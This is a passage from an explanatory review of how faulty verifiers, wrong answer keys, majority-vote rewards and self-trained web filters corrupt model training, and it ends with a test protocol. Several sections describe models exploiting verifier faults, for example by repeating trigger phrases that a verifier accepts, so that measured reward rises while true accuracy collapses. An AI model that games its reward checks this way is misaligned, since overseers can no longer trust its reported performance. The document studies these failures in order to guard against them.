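The share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts can change greatly during training, so a low rate at the start doesn't guarantee a low rate later. With the rule that accepted near misses, the share rose to almost 100% by about step 50.

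A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers at the start can still produce a less accurate model. The near-miss rule accepted answers slightly above or below the right one. When Egashira and colleagues restricted it to one side, the verifier initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. One-sided errors seem to teach a model to overestimate or underestimate, while errors on both sides don't push it in any particular direction. Similarly, a web filter that accepts exaggerated death tolls but rejects understated ones could do more harm than one that accepts more errors in total, but of both kinds.

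The researchers then trained OLMo with 51 different faults, each of which made the verifier accept any answer containing a certain three-word phrase. Two measurements on the untrained model helped explain the results. One was how often the phrase appeared. The other was its *conditional advantage*,

*C*(*t*) = average of *A*\* over the answers that contain the phrase *t*,

where *A*\* is how far an answer's true reward lies above or below the group average, in standard deviations. A positive value means that answers with the phrase tend to be right more often than other answers to the same problem. Four of the phrases show how the two measurements work together:

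| Phrase | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" was common and associated with wrong answers, and the model eventually repeated its instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers but was rarer, so the rewards for right answers outweighed its effect and the model used it less. The model used phrases associated with right answers more often, even if they were rare at first, and accuracy then levelled off.

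How reliably the fault works also matters. When the "python" rule worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting it. A developer who measured only the verifier's error rates before training couldn't have predicted most of these differences.

The researchers also replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they did this at one step in ten, the model's progress was delayed but no longer plateaued. To prevent the "python" collapse, they needed the perfect verifier at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept using the trigger, but combined it with correct reasoning. Once the faulty verifier accepted everything, the model learned only from the steps with the perfect one.

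A single pass over web pages can't produce this kind of runaway, but it could happen more slowly if authors, or the models that now write many web pages, learn what the filter accepts. People can write untrue text that fools a judge, and Gupta and Joshi report that language models acting as judges often have this weakness. They also find that errors a model can't trigger usually cause gradual or limited damage.

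### Answer keys that repeat the model's own mistakes

A web filter and the model that trains on its output may get many of the same facts wrong, because both learned from the web. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested a similar case in maths by replacing the answer key with wrong answers that the model itself had given.

Earlier researchers had done the same and found little harm. But when Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly wrong answers, they removed 16.4% of them, mostly because those answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and sometimes the checking program didn't recognise a right answer in a different format. This left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

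A Qwen maths model with 7 billion parameters scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 when it trained on these problems with every answer in the key wrong than when it trained with a correct key. It scored about the same as the all-wrong version when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over five maths tests, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong to 9.8 points with all of it wrong.

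Zhu and Kang attribute the loss to confirmation bias. The model can easily earn rewards by repeating mistakes it already tends to make, so training does little to push it toward other solutions. When they allowed it several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. The average first-attempt score would not have shown that loss.

With half of the answer key wrong, five improved training algorithms did about as well as the basic one. One of them adjusts the rewards for the verifier's known error rates, and Gupta and Joshi note that it failed even when given the true rates. It assumes that errors are random, but these depended on the question.

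Zhu and Kang also tested ordinary human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. These errors are closer to those in web text than the errors in the other experiments, because people made them while doing normal work, but the task still tests a general skill rather than separate facts.

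### When the model's majority answer is the key

Without an answer key, a training loop can have the model answer a question several times and reward the answers that match the most common one. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which only 37% of the most common answers were right at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct.

The two figures are compatible because wrong answers to maths problems are usually scattered. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to each question. On 37% of questions the majority answer is right, and so are all 16 rewards. On the other 63%, suppose that one wrong answer appears twice and the other 14 answers are all different and also wrong. The 14 get a reward of 0, which is correct, and only the two matching answers get a reward they shouldn't. The share of correct rewards is then

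0.37 + 0.63 × 14/16 = 0.92.

On those 63% of questions, however, the rewarded answer is wrong, and training makes it more common. When the wrong answer appears eight times out of 16, the share of correct rewards falls to 0.37 + 0.63 × 8/16, or about 69%. When the model gives the same answer every time, the share of correct rewards falls to 37%, which is the share of questions where the majority is right. Meanwhile, the measured reward rises, because it depends only on how many answers agree.

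Something similar seems to have happened in another run that Gupta and Joshi review. The share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising. In a third study, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its reward rose.

Training on majority answers can help for a while. One Qwen model's score on a hard competition test rose from 12.9 to 40.2 when it trained on the test questions without seeing the answers. But in one study, every reward of this kind eventually led to collapse over long runs on large datasets. Average accuracy can also fail to show the damage. In a study of three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went the other way, while the usual accuracy score stayed level or rose. A limited number of outside checks can prevent much of this, as the experiments with proofs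 and bought answers showed.

Agreement between web pages is a worse guide to the truth than agreement between maths answers, because people copy false claims from one another. Suppose 12 of 16 pages repeat a rumour and the other four give the truth. A filter that accepts only the most common version gets all 16 verdicts wrong. In the maths example, the same rule got 14 of 16 verdicts right even though the most common answer was wrong.

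### Errors that the loop can't measure

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* measured the errors that a verifier misses in a system designed to save money. A small model, the student, answers each question first. The verifier either accepts the answer or passes the question to a larger model, whose answer then helps train the student. The verifier never sees the answer key, but the researchers use it to count the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

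In the first comparison, made before any training in the loop, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini verified answers to school maths problems from Qwen students of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a student with 14 billion, probably because a better student makes more convincing mistakes. The rate was roughly level among the three largest students. A better student also makes fewer mistakes, so the share of all its answers that are wrong and accepted doesn't have to rise as steeply.

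On harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter student model, while GPT-4.1, a stronger verifier, accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all the answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the right ones. This trade-off could be worthwhile for a web filter, since false acceptances usually do more harm than false rejections, but the filter would also reject many true claims.

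The researchers then ran the loop on the school problems with the 7-billion-parameter student and GPT-4o mini as verifier. The verifier's estimate of the error in the answers users received stayed near 3% in every round, while the true error ranged from 14% to 32%. In a comparison run without training, the true error stayed near 13%.

Training only on corrected answers to the problems it had failed made the student worse, whichever larger model supplied the corrections, and repeated training eventually destroyed its ability to give answers in the right format. The blind spot didn't cause this decline by itself, but it explains why the decline didn't show up in the loop's own measure, since a verifier can't flag errors in answers it has accepted.

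These results come from one training run per setting, and the researchers ran the loop only on student models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The exact rise to 32% might not recur with another run or a better training method. But the gap between 3% and the true error is much too large to be due to chance in training.

#### The two-population model

The paper explains the gap with its model of detectable errors and the blind spot. Let *d* and *b* be their shares of all answers. Each round changes them as follows:

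*d*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *c*) *d*ₜ

*b*ₜ₊₁ = *b*ₜ − γ(*d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁) + α*b*ₜ

Here *c* is the fraction of detectable errors that training corrects, and γ is how much of that improvement carries over to the blind spot. The last term, α*b*ₜ, is the harm from training on wrongly accepted answers as if they were right. This term is zero if the student trains only on corrections.

Suppose 40% of the student's answers are wrong at the start and the verifier accepts 30% of those. Then *d* is 28% and *b* is 12%. With *c* = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the errors develop like this, as shares of all answers:

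| Round | Detectable errors | Blind spot, training on corrections only | Blind spot, also training on accepted answers (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 28.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 14.0% | 9.2% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 6.5% | 13.1% |

With corrections only, the blind spot shrinks towards *b*₀ − γ*d*₀, which is 12% − 0.2 × 28%, or 6.4%. When the student also trains on accepted answers, the blind spot shrinks for two rounds and then grows, and by the sixth round it is larger than at the start. The detectable errors fall in the same way in both cases, so the verifier's record looks equally good. The equations let the blind spot grow without limit, which is impossible, so they describe only the early rounds.

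None of the real loops in the paper improved the student, so the researchers tested the model in a simulation where a simple classifier sorted inputs into ten classes. The error users would have seen fell from 33% to 25% when the classifier trained only on corrections, and to 30% when it also trained on accepted answers. With a perfect verifier, the error fell to zero. Training on accepted errors therefore did harm, but not enough to raise the total error. The researchers built the blind spot into the simulation, so it can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be in a language model.

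A loop on web text would resemble the version that also trains on accepted answers, since the new model trains on every claim the filter accepts. But it would lack the direct corrections, because the filter removes the claims it rejects without replacing them with correct ones, so the model would have to learn the truth from other pages. Fresh human text in each round can provide that, as in the thermometer example, but only on topics where the filter accepts enough true claims.

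Assuming that the blind spot stays the same is also probably too optimistic for web text. The probes that Slocum and colleagues trained usually classified a learned falsehood as true, so a filter that falsely accepts many copies of a rumour may make its successor more likely to accept the rumour and to falsely reject pages that contradict it.

Using several verifiers helps when they make different mistakes. In the simulation, four verifiers with independent blind spots cut the remaining error from 25% to 14%. Real language models are much less independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. An old filter and a successor trained on the text it accepted may share even more mistakes, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that the accepted text is true.

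## Which error rates would be safe and how they could be shown

A model can safely train on what a filter accepts if, on nearly every question, the share of false claims in the accepted text stays below a chosen limit, and if the filter's errors don't grow from one round of training to the next. A filter that rejects everything would meet both conditions, so a developer also needs a limit on how much true text the filter rejects.

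Nobody has established by experiment which error rates meet these conditions on web text, so the calculations below are illustrations rather than published results. They show how the error rates depend on one another under simple assumptions.

### The limit for a single round

Rearranging the contamination formula gives the highest false-acceptance rate that keeps contamination within a limit *c*:

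*a* ≤ *c*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *c*)).

Suppose 10% of claims are false, the filter rejects 10% of true claims, and the developer wants contamination of at most 0.1%. Then *a*, the share of false claims the filter accepts, can be at most 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.999), or 0.81%. The table gives the highest safe value of *a* for other cases, with *r* still at 10%.

| False claims before filtering (*p*) | Limit of 0.1% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 10% |
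|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9% | 90% | any |
| 5% | 1.7% | 17% | any |
| 10% | 0.81% | 8.2% | 90% |
| 30% | 0.21% | 2.1% | 23% |
| 60% | 0.06% | 0.61% | 6.7% |

"Any" means that the text would meet the limit even if the filter accepted every false claim. The limit should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A 10% limit might be acceptable for sports trivia, since the models in *Layer of Truth* rarely gave the false version at that level, but a developer would want a much lower limit for drug doses.

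Current checkers could meet the stricter limits only on text that already contains few false claims. If GauntletScore's average error rates applied to judging truth, it would keep contamination below 1% only where at most 3.5% of claims were false, and below 0.1% only where at most 0.36% were. Accepting only the claims that its two cheap models both confidently supported would raise those maximum shares of false claims to about 18% and 2.2%, but would discard about three quarters of the true claims.

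### How common false claims are

The safe value of *a* is about 150 times higher in the table's top row than in its bottom row, so a developer needs to know the base rate. Nobody appears to have measured it properly for the web.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a well-known attempt at something similar, used 2.8 billion facts that Google's software had extracted from the web to estimate how trustworthy 119 million pages were. The software sometimes misread a page, so the method had to separate the software's mistakes from those on the page itself. It produced an estimated score for each page rather than a hand-checked count of false claims, and the web has changed a lot since.

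Fact-checkers' records give far too high a rate of false claims, because fact-checkers mostly pick claims they have reason to doubt. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analyses 214,646 published verdicts, of which 76.3% rated the claim false and 4.3% rated it true. In *Fact-check?* (2026), 8% of professional fact-checkers' verdicts were "true", but about half of the posts that social media users questioned were accurate. Even those posts aren't typical, since somebody had doubted them.

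Carefully written text has much lower error rates. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) took 700 random facts from the English Wikipedia and used an AI system to look for contradictions elsewhere in it. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed the contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. If the sampled fact is the wrong one in half of these cases, about 1.6% of the facts are false, plus any errors that no other article contradicts. *PremiseCheck* (2026) found factual errors in 4.8% of peer reviewers' comments on language-processing papers and 2.5% of those on natural-science papers.

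In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), an AI judge found a clear error in 11 of 40 AI-written training answers. If each answer made ten claims and the errors were independent, about 3.2% of the claims would be false. But 40 answers is a small sample, and nobody checked the judge's verdicts by hand.

None of these samples represents the web. A base rate of a few percent seems plausible for much ordinary text, but I expect it to be much higher for rumours and health advice. The table uses a wide range, from 1% to 60%, because the evidence doesn't justify a narrower one.

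A developer could try to estimate the base rate with the filter itself. AI models already do similar counts. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash count the incorrect factual claims in a sample of training documents, as one of several signals for selecting text. But the counter's own errors distort such a count. If a filter rejects a share *q* of all claims, then

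*q* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*r*, which gives *p* = (*q* − *r*) / *J*.

Suppose a filter rejects 11.6% of claims, and its false-rejection rate *r* and false-acceptance rate are both assumed to be 10%. The estimated share of claims that are false is then 0.016/0.8, or 2%. If *r* is really 8%, the share is 4.4%. When false claims are rare, a small error in *r* can put the estimate off by more than a factor of two.

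### Why an average can hide an unsafe filter

Suppose a crawl covers 1,000 questions and contains, for each question, 900 true claims and 100 copies of one false claim. Two filters both accept 1% of the false claims and reject 10% of the true ones, so 0.12% of the claims each filter accepts are false.

One filter spreads its errors evenly, accepting one copy of the falsehood and 810 true claims on every question, which should do very little harm. The other makes all its false acceptances on ten questions, where it accepts every copy of the falsehood and rejects every true claim as a contradiction. On those questions, the new model trains only on the falsehood. Youden's *J* is 0.89 for both filters overall, but −1 for the uneven filter on those ten questions.

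A filter that has learned a rumour would probably make errors unevenly like this. No filter is likely to meet the limits in the table on every question, so a developer also has to decide on how many questions the filter may exceed them. Exceeding them on one question in 1,000 might be acceptable for local history but not for poisons.

### Errors that pass from round to round

Let *e*ₜ be the share of false claims that the filter accepts in round *t*. A simple model of the loop is

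*e*ₜ₊₁ = *a*₀ + λ*e*ₜ.

Here *a*₀ is the false-acceptance rate of a filter that has inherited no errors, and λ is the number of new false acceptances that each old one causes in the next round. If λ is below 1, the rate settles at *a*₀/(1 − λ). These are the results when *a*₀ is 1%:

| Rounds of retraining | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
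| 1 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 6.9% | 11.0% | 32.2% |
| Eventually | 2% | 10% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

A real filter can't accept more than 100% of false claims, so the equation must stop holding at some point. But it still shows why a short test is risky. After two rounds, the rates for λ = 0.9 and λ = 1.2 are less than one percentage point apart, although only the loop with λ = 0.9 will settle.

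Even if the error rate in a loop settles, it may settle above the limit. To meet a one-round limit in the long run, *a*₀ has to be at most (1 − λ) times that limit. With the 0.81% limit from the worked example, *a*₀ can be at most 0.41% if λ is 0.5, and 0.08% if λ is 0.9.

#### When λ could exceed 1

Popular rumours are the most likely case. Suppose the web contains 1,000 copies of a rumour, and a filter that hasn't learned it accepts 300 of them. If training on those 300 copies is enough to make the next model classify the rumour as true, that model may accept all 1,000 when it filters the next crawl. The 300 old acceptances would then have caused 700 new ones, so λ would be about 2.3. This is speculative, though it fits what Slocum and colleagues found with their probes. A wrong date that appears on a single page can't spread this way, so its λ is probably much lower.

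The average λ can therefore be as misleading as the average error rate. Suppose λ is 0.2 for 99% of a filter's original errors and 1.5 for the other 1%, and *a*₀ is again 1%. The average λ is 0.21, which looks safe, but after ten rounds the errors with a λ of 1.5 account for 1.7 percentage points of the false-acceptance rate and the others for 1.2.

λ may also change as errors accumulate. While true claims on a question greatly outnumber false ones, a few extra copies of the falsehood may do little. When the two are nearly equal, a few more could tip the next model towards the falsehood, as happened with the rival rules in Krestnikov's maths experiments. A loop could then recover from small errors but not from large ones.

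Nobody appears to have measured λ for web text. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* comes closest. It tracked a verifier's true and reported errors over several rounds, but it didn't count how many new errors each accepted error caused.

#### How much an audit has to remove

An outside audit can stabilise a loop that would otherwise run away. If people find and remove a share *k* of the wrongly accepted claims before each round of training, the equation becomes

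*e*ₜ₊₁ = *a*₀ + λ(1 − *k*)*e*ₜ.

Errors stop growing without limit if λ(1 − *k*) is below 1, so *k* must exceed 1 − 1/λ. The audit has to remove more than 17% of the errors if λ is 1.2, 50% if λ is 2, and 80% if λ is 5.

An audit that barely passes this test still leaves a lot of false text. If *a*₀ = 1%, λ = 2 and the audit removes 60% of the errors, the filter's false-acceptance rate settles at 5%, and 2% of the false claims still reach the new model. If the audit removes 90% of the errors, the rate settles at 1.25%, and only about 0.13% of the false claims reach the model.

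Because *k* counts copies, investigating one popular rumour and deleting every copy of it could raise *k* considerably. An audit by another language model might barely raise *k* if that model accepts the same falsehoods as the filter.

### The judges with 81% and 92% accuracy

The closest thing to a measured threshold comes from reinforcement learning on maths problems. Gupta and Joshi, citing *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse, while those with 92% or more improved it.

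Yan and colleagues first tested judges on 2,000 answers, half of them correct, to general, logic and maths questions. They then used several of these judges to reward a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for its answers to maths problems. Two judges, Qwen3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, produced significant gains. They had scored 92.0% and 94.8% on the first test. The weaker judges included Qwen3 1.7B, with 81.1%, and Llama 3.2 3B, with 61.0%. Yan and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than Gupta and Joshi, that weaker judges "may even degrade the model's capability".

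None of the judges used for this training had an accuracy between 81.1% and 92.0%, so the experiment can't locate a threshold within that range. The threshold could also differ for another model or task.

Accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the decline. Because half of the test answers were right, an accuracy of 81.1% corresponds to a *J* of 0.62, and 92.0% to 0.84. If the judges' errors were random and *J* stayed at 0.62, then by the equation from Rad and colleagues the model should still have improved, but more slowly. The weaker judges may have made systematic errors, or become less accurate as the model's answers changed. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to bias in the weaker judges' rewards.

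A web filter also has a harder task than these judges, which were given the right answer. When Yan and colleagues withheld it, the accuracy of Qwen3 4B fell from 92.0% to 74.4%, and the best of the 12 judges they retested reached only 80.2%.

Another of their experiments is more like filtering. A Qwen maths model wrote 64 answers to each problem, a judge decided which to keep, and a Llama model trained on the kept answers. The Llama model did consistently better with gpt-oss-20b as the judge than with Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored 73.1% on the test. This supports using a more accurate filter, but doesn't show that any of these judges was accurate enough for web text.

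A judge that improves a model's maths could still let too much false text into a training set. Suppose a filter is 92% accurate, with both error rates at 8%, and 10% of the claims are false. About 1% of the claims it accepts would be false, which is ten times the stricter limit in the worked example.

### How many claims a test needs

A filter that passes a small test may only have been lucky. If its false-acceptance rate is *a*, the chance that it accepts none of *n* independent false claims is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible. For small rates,

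95% upper bound on *a* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that *a* is at most 0.81%, a filter has to reject about 370 false claims without a single mistake. To show that it is at most 0.1%, it has to reject about 3,000. These numbers apply to each topic separately, because good results on astronomy reveal little about errors on vaccines.

A test that allows no mistakes will also fail many good filters. A filter with a true error rate of 0.4%, about half the 0.81% limit, has a 23% chance of rejecting all 370 false claims. With 2,000 false claims, the developer could allow up to nine mistakes and still show that the error rate is below the limit. The same filter would pass that test about 72% of the time.

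Copies and close variants of a claim aren't independent, so for systematic errors the useful sample size is the number of different falsehoods. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) grouped 100 claims from the FEVER dataset into 43 families and resampled whole families to estimate uncertainty. If a set of 100 false claims had the same structure, and a filter accepted or rejected each family as a whole, a perfect score would show only that *a* was below about 7%, rather than 3%.

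#### Checking the accepted text directly

Finding enough false claims takes much longer than testing the filter on them. At a base rate of 10%, people would have to investigate about 3,700 random claims to find 370 false ones. A simpler option is to draw claims at random from the accepted text. If people investigate 3,000 of these and find no false ones, contamination is probably below 0.1%. The developer doesn't need to know the base rate for this, but would still need a sample of rejected claims to estimate how much true text the filter discards.

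At ten minutes per claim, investigating 3,000 accepted claims takes 500 hours. A developer can't do this for every topic, but could test 300 topics chosen at random. If all 300 passed, the developer could be fairly confident that no more than about 1% of topics exceeded the limit. Testing them would take 900,000 investigations, or about 75 person-years. For comparison, *VeriTaS* (2026) collected about 398,000 fact-checks that organisations around the world had published since 2016. Testing for a 1% contamination limit would take a tenth of the work, or about 7.5 person-years, which a large AI company could easily afford.

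### What can make a test misleading

#### Wrong reference labels

The limits are so low that the people who label the test claims can easily make more mistakes than the filter is allowed. Suppose a share *m* of the claims labelled false are actually true. The measured false-acceptance rate is then

(1 − *m*)*a* + *m*(1 − *r*).

If *m* is 5%, *a* is 0.5% and *r* is 10%, the test gives a rate of about 5%, which is ten times the true rate, so a good filter would fail.

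Such mistakes are common in existing datasets. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a set of judgments on steps in maths solutions. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* reports that in FEVEROUS, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported could have received a different label if the annotators had used another article.

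Having several people check each item helps. In *SMOL* (2025), three people rated the factual accuracy of each of 584 documents and cited their sources. Agreement between pairs of raters was high, at 0.82 to 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is still far too much disagreement for testing a 0.1% limit, so someone would have to investigate the disputed cases.

People can recheck every apparent false acceptance because there should be few of them, and this would stop good filters from failing because of bad labels. But rechecking can't catch a falsehood that the people believe and the filter accepts, such as the wrong melting point in the alloy example. To check some claims, people therefore need an original record or a new measurement.

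#### Judges that make the same mistakes

A developer might try to avoid the cost of human checks by asking several AI models and accepting only their shared verdict. Kohli (2026) tested how much this helps in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the study Gupta and Joshi cite. Nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, 100 people had also chosen a label, and Kohli treated the most common choice as correct.

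The value of a panel depends on how often its members err on the same items. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, *n* judges are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. By this formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth less than 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time.

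Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed on, so a panel would probably do better on plain factual claims. But a panel whose own error rate is unknown can't show that the filter's error rate is below 1% or 0.1%. A panel is more useful for deciding which claims people should investigate first, as long as people also check some claims that all the judges agree on.

#### Drift

A filter's error rates can change with the text it judges, even if the filter stays the same. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had the same models judge solutions from 15 different models. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, accepted 32% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3 32B.

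Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions were more convincing. The pattern was similar for knowledge questions and reasoning in ordinary language.

Gupta and Joshi cite this result as evidence that a verifier gets worse as the model it judges improves. The result supports that conclusion only indirectly, because Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one model through training. It is still a good reason not to rely on an old test. If the filter in the worked example worsened by the same factor, its false-acceptance rate would rise from 0.81% to 2.1%, and contamination from 0.1% to about 0.26%. If better models also write fewer false claims, the lower base rate could offset this increase.

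### A test protocol

A developer who wanted to show that a filter was safe could proceed as follows.

1. **Set the limits in advance.** The developer chooses the highest acceptable contamination for each kind of question, the share of questions that may exceed it, and how much true text the filter may reject. They also decide how to treat unverifiable claims.

2. **Sample the web, not a benchmark.** Common Crawl's index lists every page in a crawl, so researchers can draw pages with known probabilities, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) does. That study used only pages with at least 500 characters of readable text, which made up 58% of the captured pages. A filter test should also include shorter pages if the developer plans to train on them. The sample should cover different topics, languages and dates, with extra claims from topics where a falsehood is common or dangerous.

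3. **Have people investigate the claims.** At least two people check each claim without seeing the filter's verdict, and record their evidence. A third settles disagreements. Claims that nobody can settle stay in the results as a separate group, because dropping them would make the filter look better than it is.

4. **Freeze the filter and use new claims.** The authors of *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* warn that their main results don't estimate performance on unseen claims, because they had used all 293 claims during development. A safety test needs claims that the filter's developers have never seen. The developer should then publish *a*, *r* and contamination for each topic, with margins of error that treat variants of a claim as one family.

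5. **Measure how errors spread.** The developer trains two models on the same accepted text, but adds known false claims to one set. Both models then filter the same new crawl. If the developer added 10,000 false claims and the model that read them accepts 4,000 more false claims than the other, λ is about 0.4. The added claims should include rumours with many copies as well as isolated errors, and the developer should report λ separately for each. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

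6. **Repeat the outside checks every round.** Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. For a web filter, each round needs a fresh random sample of accepted and rejected claims from the latest crawl. If the upper bound on contamination exceeds the limit on too many questions, or λ(1 − *k*) may be 1 or more for any important group of claims, the developer shouldn't train on the new text. They should go back to the last dataset that passed, and investigate the claims that caused the failure.
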